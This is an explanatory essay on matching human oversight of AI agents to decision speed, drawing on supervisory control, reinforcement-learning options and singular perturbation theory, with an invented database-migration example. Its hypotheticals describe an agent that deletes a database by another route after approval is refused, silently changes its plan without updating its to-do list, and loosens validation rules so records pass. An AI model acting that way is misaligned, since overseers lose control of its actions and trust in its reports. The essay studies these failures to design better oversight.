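# Matching human oversight to how fast an AI agent makes its decisions

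## Why an agent's speed limits human oversight

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent works out how to reach its goal and changes files, databases or accounts along the way. Human oversight means supervising the agent so that people can notice and correct its failures. This is difficult because an agent can take several actions a minute for hours, while a person needs time to notice a decision, understand it and respond. Some decisions stay open long enough for a person to review them properly, but many do not and need another form of oversight.

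### What an agent is and why its decisions form layers

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text. The model alone changes nothing outside itself. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe an agent as a model inside a control loop, together with an interface to its tools, a record of the current state and a set of permissions. The model picks a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to pick its next step. The damage an agent can do depends on its permissions at least as much as on its model, so a weak model with broad credentials can do more damage than a strong one with no authority to act.

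Unlike older software that runs without a person at the controls, an agent also chooses the procedure. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) count a program as an agent only if it plans autonomously as well as acts, which excludes tools that merely complete a programmer's line of code. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe the user as delegating both the task and discretion, the judgement about how to do it. The agent turns a goal into a plan and then carries it out, and it can depart from what the user meant at either step.

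These decisions vary widely in size and can be sorted into three layers. An action is a single step, such as one command. A sub-task choice determines which piece of work the agent does next and how. A plan decision sets the goal, the design or the order of work, which shapes many later steps.

Engineers knew this kind of layering from other machinery long before language models. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop on people who supervise automated systems, discussed the rule that the reasons for a decision lie one level up and the means of carrying it out lie one level down. So a reviewer who sees only a command to delete a table can't judge it without finding the sub-task it serves and the plan that the sub-task serves. The report also warned that activity at one level tends to be hidden from people working at another,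 which is efficient while all goes well but a serious handicap once something breaks.

### The running example

A company has an agent move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The job takes eight hours, and one engineer supervises it. The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Layer | Example | Number in eight hours | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
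| Action | Copy one batch of records | 2,400 | 12 seconds |
| Sub-task choice | Do the billing addresses next, and convert their format first | 40 | 12 minutes |
| Plan decision | Copy in batches instead of all at once | 4 | 2 hours |

On average, a sub-task choice governs 60 actions and a plan decision governs 600. One of the 2,400 actions deletes the old database. It takes a second and nobody can undo it. The agent keeps working during reviews, so it takes another five actions for every minute the engineer spends reading.

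Database migration is an ordinary task. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers at work, one of whom brought a database migration to the session. Dhanorkar and colleagues give a real example of the danger, an agent made by the software company Replit that erased databases.

### Supervisory control

Researchers who study people and machines call the engineer's position supervisory control, in which a person directs and monitors an automatic system instead of operating it by hand. The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed the idea for aircraft, power stations, undersea vehicles and factory robots. Sheridan and Hennessy explain that the term comes from an analogy with managing staff. A supervisor gives general directions, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions, then summarize what happened. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees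 a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors.

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five functions. The supervisor plans what the system is to do, teaches it the plan ("instruct" in the 1984 report), monitors it as it runs, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the episode to plan better next time. In the migration, the engineer would settle the order of work with the agent, write its instructions, follow its log, halt it if records began to go missing, and revise the instructions before the next migration. A list published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) has six functions, with diagnosing problems as a separate step before intervention.

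The functions form loops of different lengths. Small adjustments happen within monitoring, with little or no delay. Intervening leads back to teaching after a longer delay, and learning feeds into planning at the longest intervals. Sheridan and Hennessy assumed that nobody can follow all the events in a complex, partly autonomous system at once, or absorb every relevant fact even with full access to it. In the nuclear plants of their day, electronics triggered the emergency safeguards in extreme conditions, while operators took the follow-up actions and handled milder faults.

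Automation moves the supervisor's effort away from monitoring and intervening, the middle of this cycle. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. A supervisor who monitors closely enough to step in at every action removes the autonomy that made the automation useful. Monitoring is also the function people perform worst over long periods, because their attention drifts and odd readings come to look normal. Planning and teaching before the run, and learning after it, remain effective. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a further difficulty, an "irony of automation". As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) retells it, the more a system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness decay, so the operator is least ready when most needed.

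Developers' use of coding agents fits this account fairly well. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed set limits for an agent, drafted plans with it and checked its output at the end, but rarely watched it in real time. Park and colleagues had to change Sheridan's stages to describe their 19 developers. Teaching had largely merged into planning, because a plan in plain language already serves as the agent's instructions. They also had to add a stage called "wait", in which the developer leaves the agent running and does something else. Some developers planned the next task during this stage, and one watched YouTube. The researchers then coded 30 online discussion threads. Of 1,114 passages about supervision, 366 were about reviewing finished work, 204 about planning and only 73 about monitoring.

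I would use those counts only for a rough ordering, since they measure what developers write about rather than how they spend their time.

Both studies are also small, and 12 of the 17 interviewees worked for the same company as the interviewers. Dhanorkar and colleagues also suspect that monitoring was missing partly because the developers they studied had split the work into small pieces, which left little to watch and made the results easy to check afterwards. If so, the shift is partly a choice about how to delegate, not just a lapse of attention.

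A manager can give an experienced employee a complex job, set the goals and look at the results, because the employee has years of training and unwritten knowledge of what the organisation cares about. Baum and colleagues argue that an agent has no such background, so its supervisor has to state those concerns explicitly beforehand. In the migration, a human administrator would probably keep the old database for a few weeks without being told, but the engineer can't count on the agent to do the same.

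### Approving, watching and setting rules

People often use the phrase "a human in the loop" for all human involvement, even though the arrangements can be quite different. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish these arrangements by what happens if the person does nothing.

A person is a gate if nothing happens without them. An approval prompt, which is a request that a person allow one action before it runs, is a gate. If the system carries on by default and the person can only stop or change it, the person is a switch. The two can look almost identical on a screen, and the difference matters mainly when nobody responds. If the engineer is away from the desk, a command with the message "approve this command" waits, while one with the message "this command will run in 60 seconds unless you cancel" runs.

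A person can also set limits before the system runs and revise them later based on its behaviour. This arrangement includes standing rules, which are limits or instructions that apply to every later action. Baum and Laux illustrate all three arrangements with one car. The driver must confirm each lane change (a gate), can override the route that the car picks (a switch), and has no time to intervene when the car brakes in an emergency, but may have adjusted the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand. The same person holds all three roles in a single journey, so the question of whether a human is in the loop has to be asked separately for each kind of decision rather than for the car as a whole.

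The arrangements differ in how quickly a person must respond. With a gate on every action, the engineer in the migration would have to read, understand and answer in under 12 seconds, 2,400 times in a row, or the job would run late. Watching with the power to interrupt causes no delay, but it helps only while someone can still stop or reverse the action, and the deletion is over in a second. Rules don't require the engineer to react quickly, but someone has to foresee the case, which is why the proposal by Baum and colleagues for oversight through rules set in advance keeps conditions under which the agent must turn to a person.

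Baum and Laux treat reading the logs the next morning as a form of correction that can change the system's future behaviour but not the decision under review. They draw the line at whether the person can act before the decision takes effect, however long that takes. A daily check counts as timely if the agent's changes don't take effect until the check is done.

### What makes a review meaningful

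A person can occupy any of these positions and still make no difference. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh give four conditions for meaningful review: knowledge of the system, observation of what matters, control over the outcome, and timely intervention. Timely intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button doesn't help a user who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

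Suppose the company adds an approval prompt before the deletion, and the engineer answers it. Either a yes or a no can fail each of the conditions.

- Knowledge: the engineer approves without knowing that this agent treats a copy as complete once the number of rows matches, whatever the rows contain.
- Observation: the engineer knows about that habit but approves all the same, because the prompt shows only the delete command, and the warning about 300 blank addresses sits in a log from five hours earlier.
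- Control: the engineer sees the warning and refuses, but the refusal blocks only that one command. The agent still holds its credentials and deletes the database with a different command.
- Timely intervention: the prompt lapses after a minute and the deletion goes ahead. The engineer, busy with an earlier sub-task, approves it three minutes later.

In all four cases, the company's records show that a human responded to the deletion, but the customers' data is gone. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues more generally that a human in the loop has no meaningful control if they have the wrong evidence or if the consequential change has already happened.

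Speed most obviously affects the last condition, but it weakens the others too. An agent that acts quickly produces a great deal to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. They exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 250 words a minute. Every step was recorded, but hardly any user would have read the record. Mitchell and colleagues add that the overseer is usually also the user, who must approve steps while trying to get the job finished. Speed also reduces the overseer's knowledge, though more slowly. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found code they had not written harder to understand, and one spent a good while working out how to change a font size.

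A slower agent would give the engineer more time to review each action, and for a few decisions a pause is worth the delay. Pausing before all 2,400 actions would leave the engineer with just as much to review and a longer day over which their attention could lapse. People seem to look harder at larger decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Part of that gap must come from the commands themselves, most of which are probably routine and deserve approval.

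## List the agent's decisions and time them

Finding out which decisions a person can review starts with an inventory of what the agent decides. It has one row for each kind of decision, so a job with thousands of actions may need only a dozen rows. The agent's tools and permissions show which actions it could take, including ones it has never taken, and logs of earlier runs show how often it takes the others. Its instructions and any written plan show the slower decisions it makes.

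Two decisions belong in the same row only if they have similar effects and someone could undo them in the same way. In the migration, copying a batch and deleting the old database are both single commands, but they need separate rows because one deletion would not be noticeable in an average over 2,400 actions.

### Four times for each decision

Each row records four times:

- The interval is the time between one decision of this kind and the next.
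- The time in force is how long the decision goes on governing what the agent does.
- The time to visibility is how long the effects take to appear somewhere that a person or an automatic check will actually look.
- The reversal window is the time after an action during which someone can still undo its effects at acceptable cost.

The shortest interval is worth recording along with the average, because an average of 12 seconds could mean a steady pace or a burst of 50 commands followed by nearly ten minutes of waiting. The burst is much harder to follow.

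The company also has to settle what cost it would accept. Suppose it will redo up to an hour of the agent's work, which is 300 actions, but won't lose any customer data. Suppose too that the agent finishes copying after seven hours and deletes the old database half an hour later. With these invented figures, the inventory looks like this:

| Decision | Interval | Time in force | Time to visibility | Reversal window |
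|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one batch of records | 12 seconds | 5 seconds | Up to 12 minutes | At least 30 minutes |
| Do the billing addresses next | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | At least 30 minutes |
| Copy in batches instead of all at once | 2 hours | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Delete the old database | Once | 1 second | 1 second | None |

The agent counts the rows at the end of each sub-task, so missing records show up within 12 minutes. The engineer can have a batch copied again for as long as the old database exists, which is seven and a half hours for the first batch and 30 minutes for the last.

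The plan decision has a different weakness. Customers keep editing their records during the job, and copying in batches misses any edit to a batch the agent has already copied. Comparing the two databases every half hour would reveal the problem. After an hour, changing the plan means redoing more than 300 actions, which is more than the company will accept.

The time a person has to notice a problem, understand it and respond is the reversal window minus the time to visibility. That is at least 18 minutes for a copied batch, 30 minutes for the plan decision and nothing for the deletion. If a person needs longer than this, checking afterwards can't prevent the harm, so the decision needs a check beforehand or a limit on what the agent may do.

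The answer also depends on what goes wrong. A row count reveals missing records but not blank addresses. Unless someone reads the warning in the log, the blank addresses might not be noticed until the next billing run, say two weeks later, when the old database is gone. The same copying action therefore leaves at least 18 minutes to act on missing records but no time to act on blank addresses. Each row in the list should use the fault that would take longest to notice, among those the company would mind.

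### Short decisions with permanent effects

The decisions that last longest aren't necessarily the most important. A deletion that takes a second can be permanent, while a plan that runs for a week may be easy to change every morning.

An inventory needs separate rows for test and live systems, even when the commands are identical, because the consequences depend largely on where the agent acts. Zhu and Cai contrast simulated worlds, which can look boundless and still be reset at will, with a short call to a live bank or hospital system. Deleting a table does almost no harm in a test copy but may be disastrous in the live database.

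Reversal windows also depend on one another. Deleting the old database ends the engineer's chance to repair bad copies in every batch. For this reason, "until the old database is deleted" is often a more accurate table entry than a number of minutes. In other jobs, the window might close when a backup expires or a product is released to customers.

Other decisions gradually become harder to reverse as the agent builds on them. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses a dependency, which is outside software that its code will rely on, and then builds components and tests around it. By the time a developer looks at the result, changing the dependency may mean redoing much of the work. But if the agent is stopped earlier, the developer may not yet know enough to judge the choice. The paper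 sets out a research agenda and contains no measurements of how quickly choices become harder to reverse, so a company would have to use its own logs to count how much later work depends on each choice.

Some actions can be remedied but not reversed. If an agent emails the wrong price to a thousand customers, the company can send a correction but can't unsend the message, so the reversal window is zero. Even when an action can be undone, someone must have the permissions and knowledge to undo it. Backups and delayed deletion can lengthen the window, but a backup that nobody has restored is weak evidence that the data can be recovered.

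The inventory should note when a decision first appears in the agent's plan as well as when the agent carries it out, because there may be a long time to review even an irreversible action before it runs. If the agent's first plan included the line "remove the old database once the copy is complete", the engineer had seven and a half hours to strike it out. The engineer would have no such opportunity if the agent decided on the deletion only 12 seconds before running it.

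### The options framework

Reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards which actions to take, has a formal description of decisions that last. Its standard model moves in single steps: the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. The model has no place for a course of action that runs for a variable time. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, added one, which they called an option. It has three parts:

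- The initiation set, *I*, contains the states in which the option may start.
- The policy, *π*, gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs.
- The termination condition, *β*, gives the probability that the option ends in each state it reaches.

The agent picks an option that the current state allows and takes an action according to the option's policy, *π*. The environment moves to a new state, *s*, where the option either ends, with probability *β(s)*, or continues with another action. A single action counts as an option that always ends after one step, and an option can select other options, so the same three parts can describe an action, a sub-task choice or a plan decision.

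Suppose the agent chooses the sub-task "do the billing addresses next, and convert their format first", and the addresses fill 30 batches. The option can start in any state where the agent can read the old address table and write to the new one. The policy is to convert the next batch if any remain unconverted, and otherwise to copy the next one. The termination condition is 0 until the agent has copied all 30 batches, then 1. The option takes 60 actions, or 12 minutes.

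Now suppose each action has a 1% chance of causing an unexpected error that ends the option. The expected number of actions falls to (1 − 0.99^60) / 0.01, which is about 45, or nine minutes. The chance of an error before the work is complete is 45%. How long a decision stays in force therefore depends partly on the environment, so a range describes it better than a single number.

The engineer could cap that range with a timeout that requires the agent to stop after 20 minutes, finished or not. This needs a slightly more general kind of option, which Sutton and colleagues call semi-Markov, because stopping depends on how long the option has been running as well as on the current state.

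An agent can also abandon an option before finishing it. In Sutton and colleagues' method, the agent compares the value of continuing with the value of choosing again at each step. They prove that switching whenever a new choice is worth more does at least as well as always finishing, if the values are correct. Most language-model agents don't calculate such values explicitly, but they do drop one piece of work for another, so an engineer who approves a sub-task can't assume that the agent will finish it.

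Sutton and colleagues also tested the framework on a simulated grid of four rooms. When the goal was a doorway, a planning program using options for walking to doorways found the best route from every square in two rounds of calculation. With single steps, two rounds covered only the squares within two steps of the goal. But when they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could never reach it. Similarly, a reviewer who looks only at the boundaries between sub-tasks has far less to read but will miss a deletion in the middle of a sub-task.

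### Levels in driving and in plant control

In human factors, the study of people working with machines, the Dutch psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels in 1985. At the strategic level, the driver chooses a destination and a route. At the tactical level, the driver decides within seconds whether to overtake or turn. At the operational level, the driver steers and brakes, mostly automatically and in a fraction of a second. These levels correspond roughly to an agent's plan decisions, sub-task choices and actions.

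In 1983 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who studied operators of industrial plants, sorted human behaviour into three levels by how a person controls it. Skill-based behaviour is practised and runs without conscious attention. In rule-based behaviour, the person recognises a familiar situation and applies a known procedure. When no procedure fits, the person uses knowledge-based behaviour, reasoning from the goal and an understanding of how the system works. The same task can move between levels as a person gains experience or as conditions change.

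Rasmussen's levels separate routine decisions from those that need thought, which timing alone doesn't do. Copying the thousandth batch and deleting the old database both take a moment, but the copying follows a routine, while the deletion calls for thought about what else might still use the data. An inventory could usefully mark which decisions the agent faces for the first time.

Neither account fully fits language-model agents. In Michon's account, a driver steers without deliberating but has to think about a route. An agent may use the same model, in the same loop, to choose both a copying command and a new plan. Zhu and Cai trace this pattern to ReAct, an early design that alternates written reasoning with actions and their results. A decision that changes the whole job can therefore come at the same 12-second pace as every other decision. Rasmussen's levels have a related weakness,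 because a person in an unfamiliar situation often hesitates or asks for help, while an agent may answer a new problem as fluently as an old one.

Some agents keep a plan in a separate file or planning module. In others, the plan exists only as text among the model's earlier outputs, and the agent can revise it or stop following it without announcing a change. Where a decision is kept can also matter. Zhu and Cai distinguish the text of a conversation from stored memory, a task record that survives interruptions, and lasting authority to act. If the engineer closes the session, a plan in the conversation may end with it, but a password the agent obtained under that plan may still work.

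The safer way to assign a decision to a layer is to ask how much later work depends on it. Installing a dependency belongs with the plan decisions if the next 500 actions rely on it, even though it looks like an action because it takes one command.

### Recovering the layers from a log

A usable log needs timestamps, commands and their results, changes to the agent's to-do list, and the text in which the agent explains its next steps. The analyst first marks clear boundaries like completed to-do items, then looks for less obvious ones, such as a long pause, a switch to different files or a new tool. Each stretch between boundaries is a candidate option, so the analyst notes where it started, what the agent was doing and why it ended.

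A few lines from the migration show what can go wrong:

| Time | Log entry | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Adds "billing addresses next, convert first" to the to-do list | Sub-task choice |
| 10:00:12 | Converts batch 1 | Action |
| 10:03:00 | Converts batch 15 | Action |
| 10:03:12 | Writes "the new database accepts the old format, so skip conversion for all remaining tables" | Plan decision |
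| 10:03:24 | Copies batch 1 | Action |

The agent changed the plan for the rest of the job in a single step and did not update its to-do list. A log containing only its commands would show conversions followed by copies, as the original sub-task required. The only sign of a change would be that the agent switched to copying after 15 batches instead of 30.

Commands can be ambiguous even when nothing has gone wrong. Sutton and colleagues point out that an agent in the same state may act differently depending on which option it is following. Conversely, the agent may issue the same command for different purposes. For example, it might count the rows in the old address table to check a copy or to prepare for the deletion. The analyst needs the surrounding text to identify the purpose, but that text is the agent's own account and may be wrong, so it helps to check it against what changed in the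 files and databases.

After marking the boundaries, the analyst counts, for each suspected plan decision, the later actions that someone would have to redo if it were reversed. A second person should label part of the log independently. If the two disagree about where sub-tasks begin, the average intervals in the inventory are less reliable than they look. The analyst can get the intervals and the times in force from the log, but usually not the reversal windows. Those depend on backups, permissions and what other people do with the results, so the analyst has to ask whoever runs the affected systems or try an undo on a test copy.

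### Running time and METR's time horizon

The log also shows how long the agent runs, which is easy to confuse with the time horizon, a widely quoted measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task an agent should complete with a given reliability, most often 50%, where length is the time a human expert takes. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, runs each agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agent's success against the human times. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

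In May 2026, METR warned that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, and an agent five times faster would finish a 16-hour task in just over three hours. An agent can also spend hours on a short task by repeating it, as in the migration. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that reasoning, most of the migration is one very short task, repeated.

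The horizon is also imprecise. METR (2026) estimated it at 4 hours 49 minutes for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software work. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely change the rate at which they double. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

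For oversight, the bigger problem is that the horizon measures task difficulty. As Zhu and Cai point out, the time a person would need for a task isn't the time an agent can safely go unattended. Anthropic's measurements of how long its coding agent works between a user's messages are more useful for an inventory, though a company's own logs are better still. A success rate also leaves out what happens when the agent fails. METR's measure records the same failure whether an agent gives up on a migration or deletes the only copy of the data.

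## Test whether the fast and slow layers are separate

The engineer in the migration has time to review four plan decisions properly, but not 2,400 actions. Reviewing only the plan is enough if the engineer can reliably predict from it roughly what the agent will do.

Control engineers have a similar problem. The current in an electric motor settles much faster than the motor's speed changes, so an engineer designing a speed controller often assumes the current has already settled and ignores its changes. Mathematicians have worked out when this shortcut is safe, and their conditions are a useful guide to what can go wrong when a person reviews only an agent's plan.

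### The model with a slow part and a fast part

The standard model has two equations:

*dx/dt = f(x, z)*

*ε dz/dt = g(x, z)*

Here *x* is the state of the slow layer, *z* is the state of the fast layer and *t* is time. The functions *f* and *g* determine how each state changes. Dividing the second equation by *ε* shows that *z* changes at a speed of *g/ε*, so a small *ε* makes *z* fast. This *ε* is the separation ratio, the time the fast layer takes to settle divided by the time over which the slow layer changes. The model is usually called the singular perturbation model, "singular" because setting *ε* to zero removes a differential equation. *Applications of Singular Perturbation Techniques to Control Problems* (Kokotovic, 1983) surveys its use in engineering.

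That step produces the first of two simpler models. With *ε* at zero, the second equation becomes 0 = *g(x, z)*, which has no rates of change in it. Its solution, *z = h(x)*, is the value at which the fast part rests when the slow part is at *x*. Putting it into the first equation gives the reduced model, which contains only the slow state:

*dx/dt = f(x, h(x))*

The second model describes how the fast part gets to its resting value. It uses a faster clock, *τ = t/ε*, on which the original equations become *dz/dτ = g(x, z)* and *dx/dτ = ε f(x, z)*. As *ε* shrinks, *x* barely moves on this clock, so the model treats it as fixed:

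*dz/dτ = g(x, z)*, with *x* constant

Engineers call this the boundary-layer model, a name that goes back to Ludwig Prandtl's 1904 work on the thin layer of fluid next to a surface.

For an agent, *x* would describe the plan and how far the work has strayed from it, and *z* would describe what the actions are doing now. *h(x)* would describe what the actions do once the agent has settled into carrying out the plan. An engineer who reviews only the plan is in effect using the reduced model and guessing *h*. For example, if the plan reads "copy the billing addresses", the engineer has to know whether this agent also checks their contents.

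### Tikhonov's theorem

The Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov worked out in the late 1940s and early 1950s when the reduced model is a good approximation. For smooth enough *f* and *g*, his theorem needs four conditions:

- For each slow state *x*, the fast part has a resting value *h(x)*, with no other resting value right next to it.
- The resting value is stable. With *x* fixed, the fast part stays close to *h(x)* after a small disturbance and returns to it, and one size of disturbance is small enough for every *x*.
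- The fast part starts at a point from which it will move to *h(x)*.
- The reduced model has exactly one solution from the starting time up to some finite time *T*.

If all four hold, then as *ε* approaches zero, the true slow state approaches the reduced model's solution over the whole period up to *T*. The fast state approaches *h(x)* over the same period, except for a short stretch at the start.

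The lecture notes *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems* give the size of both effects under somewhat stronger conditions. The errors are of order *ε*, and the opening stretch lasts for a time of order *ε* |log *ε*|. If *ε* is 0.01 and one unit of slow time is two hours, that stretch lasts roughly five and a half minutes.

The stability condition is the easiest to overlook because you can't tell from the reduced model whether it holds. Solving *g(x, z)* = 0 finds every point where the fast part could rest, including unstable ones like the top of a hill, where a ball can balance but the slightest push sends it away.

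Simple counterexamples show that even if the fast part is stable at every slow state, the disturbance it can absorb may shrink towards zero as the slow state approaches some value. An agent might likewise recover easily from errors in the first hour and hardly at all once the disk is nearly full. Tikhonov himself was wrong about this. Lobry, Sari and Touhami (1998), in *On Tykhonov's theorem for convergence of solutions of slow and fast systems*, explain that he required stability at each slow state and believed he had proved that, if the slow states lay in a closed and bounded region, the fast part could absorb disturbances of the same size at all of them.

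The fast part's starting point can matter just as much. In one of Kokotovic's examples, the fast state *z* can settle at either of two values, with a tipping point at *z* = 2 between them. If *z* starts below 2, the slow state *x* decays steadily. If *z* starts above 2, *x* becomes infinite in the reduced model at a time of about 2.8. The equations and the starting value of *x* are the same in both cases, so nobody could predict the outcome from that value alone.

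### A worked example

Let *x* be the agent's distance from its plan and *z* the correction it is making:

*dx/dt = z*

*ε dz/dt = −(z + x)*

A positive *x* means the work has strayed in one direction, and a negative *z* brings it back. Setting *ε* to zero gives *z = −x*, a correction equal and opposite to the distance. The reduced model is therefore *dx/dt = −x*, so the distance decays at rate 1 and about 37% of it remains after one unit of time. In the boundary-layer model, *dz/dτ = −(z + x)*, any gap between *z* and *−x* shrinks, so the fast part is stable.

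These equations are simple enough to solve exactly. Trying a solution proportional to *e^(λt)* gives *ελ² + λ + 1 = 0*, and therefore

*λ = (−1 ± √(1 − 4ε)) / 2ε*

| *ε* | Slow rate of decay | Fast rate of decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 8.9 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | Oscillation, shrinking at rate 0.5 | Same oscillation |

When *ε* is 0.01, the reduced model's rate of 1 is wrong by about 1%. At 0.1 the error is 13%. At 0.25 the two rates meet, and beyond that the layers are no longer separate. The reduced model has no oscillation, but when *ε* is 1, an agent that starts away from its plan with no correction under way comes back, overshoots by 16% of the original distance and oscillates around the plan with a period of about 7.3 time units.

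Now reverse the sign of the fast equation:

*ε dz/dt = z + x*

Setting *ε* to zero still gives *z = −x*, so the reduced model is unchanged. But the exact solutions now come from *ελ² − λ − 1 = 0*. At *ε* = 0.01, one part of the solution decays at a rate of 0.99. The other grows at a rate of about 101, because a correction that is slightly too strong makes the next one stronger. If a unit of time is two hours, the growing part multiplies more than 20,000-fold within a 12-minute sub-task.

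Speeding up the fast layer would make this worse, since the growth rate is roughly 1/*ε*. A large difference in speed helps only if the fast layer is stable, so it isn't evidence that plan review is safe.

### What to ask about an agent

Each condition has a counterpart that someone can look for in an agent's logs.

| Condition | Question about the agent | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| A resting value exists | Under a fixed plan, do the actions arrive at one recognisable result? | Repeat a sub-task from the same starting point and compare results; look for the agent switching back and forth between two fixes |
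| It is stable | Does the agent correct a small error without help? | Follow each fault to its repair, and count the new faults that the repair caused |
| It is equally stable everywhere | Does the agent still recover late in the job, or under an unusual plan? | Compare recoveries by hour and by plan |
| The start is close enough | Does the agent recover when it begins with damaged or unexpected data? | Compare runs by their starting data |
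| *ε* is small | Does the agent settle well before the plan changes? | Divide the slowest recovery by the shortest time between plan changes |
| The period is finite | Has the agent run for this long before? | Compare the planned run with the longest one in the logs |

Logs of successful runs may contain very few faults, in which case the engineer has to introduce some on a test copy.

The separation ratio divides the time the agent takes to correct a problem by the time between plan decisions. It's easy to use the time between actions instead. In the migration, that mistake means dividing 12 seconds by two hours, which gives a reassuring 0.0017 but doesn't account for how long corrections take.

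That time depends on the fault. If a copying command times out and the agent gets it to work within three actions, the fault lasts 36 seconds and the ratio is 0.005. Missing records can stay missing until the row count at the end of the sub-task, up to 12 minutes later, so the ratio is about 0.1. The row count never reveals blank addresses, so that fault has no settling time and fails the stability condition.

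An average recovery time over repaired faults would leave out any the agent never repairs. If the agent repaired 19 faults in 36 seconds each and never repaired the twentieth, the average would still be 36 seconds. The results should list unrepaired faults separately.

No particular ratio guarantees safety. The threshold of 0.25 applies only to the two equations in the worked example, and another system would have a different one. A ratio near 1 is still a clear warning, because the engineer would be reviewing a plan before the effects of the previous one had settled.

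### Loops that make errors grow

Some agents create new faults as they repair old ones. Suppose an agent's plan is to copy all records to the new database and fix any errors. The database rejects a few records, so the agent loosens the validation rules. More bad records get in and make later steps fail, so the agent loosens the rules again, all without changing its plan.

Counting the new faults each repair causes shows whether the number of faults in such a loop will shrink or grow. If ten faults appear and each repair causes half a new fault on average, the agent will finish after about 20 repairs. If each repair causes 1.1 new faults, there will be more than 100 faults after 25 rounds of repairs. In the second case, the fast layer itself needs limits that keep it stable, because an engineer can't make up for the growth by reading the plan more carefully.

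### Small biases that add up

A stable fast layer can still carry the work away from the plan. In the worked example, suppose the correction settles at *b − x* instead of *−x*, where *b* is a small constant bias. The reduced model becomes *dx/dt = b − x*, so the agent comes to rest at a distance *b* from the plan. Tang, Krstić and Poveda (2024), in *Fixed-Time Input-to-State Stability for Singularly Perturbed Systems via Composite Lyapunov Functions*, prove a far more general result of this kind. Under their conditions, a system with lasting but bounded disturbances reaches only the neighbourhood of its target.

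This case is fairly harmless because the agent keeps comparing its work with the plan. If it stops comparing them, the correction settles at *b* regardless of the distance, the reduced model becomes *dx/dt = b*, and the distance grows for as long as the agent runs.

The worst case is an error that feeds on itself, for example because the agent checks each result against its own previous result. If every action increases the distance from the plan by 0.1%, the distance grows as follows:

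| Actions | Growth | Same stretch of the migration |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6% | One sub-task |
| 600 | 82% | One plan decision |
| 2,400 | Elevenfold | The whole job |

Every one of those actions would pass a check that tolerates errors of 1%. The total error grows large because the individual errors are all in the same direction. Independent random errors of 0.1% in either direction would mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 5% after 2,400 actions.

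The boundary-layer test can't reveal any of this, because the fast part settles promptly each time, but the reviewer's guess about where it settles is wrong. The log has to include a comparison with something the agent's errors can't have affected, such as the old database. If that comparison is made at the end of each sub-task and the agent corrects any errors it reveals, the growth never exceeds 6%.

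Errors can also build up without any bias, because Tikhonov's basic theorem covers only a finite period. *A note on the Tikhonov theorem on an infinite interval* (Banasiak, 2019) gives an example with predators and prey. The prey move quickly between a grazing ground and a refuge, and the predators hunt only in the grazing ground. The reduced model treats the prey as one population and predicts endless cycles. In the full model, when *ε* is small, the populations settle at fixed levels if they start close enough to them. With *ε* at 0.05, the two models agree well at first and then diverge.

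The approximation extends to unlimited time only if the reduced model is itself stable. Lobry and colleagues prove a version of this result that requires the slow state to start where the reduced model will bring it to a stable resting point. An agent that regularly checks its work against the plan might resemble such a system, but an agent that never does might look fine in an eight-hour test and still be unsafe to leave running for months.

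### Actions that rewrite the plan

The model assumes that *x* changes slowly whatever *z* does. When the agent in the migration log dropped format conversion partway through a sub-task, the plan changed as fast as an action, so the job had no slow layer for that step. An engineer who had approved the original plan a few minutes earlier was relying on a plan the agent no longer followed.

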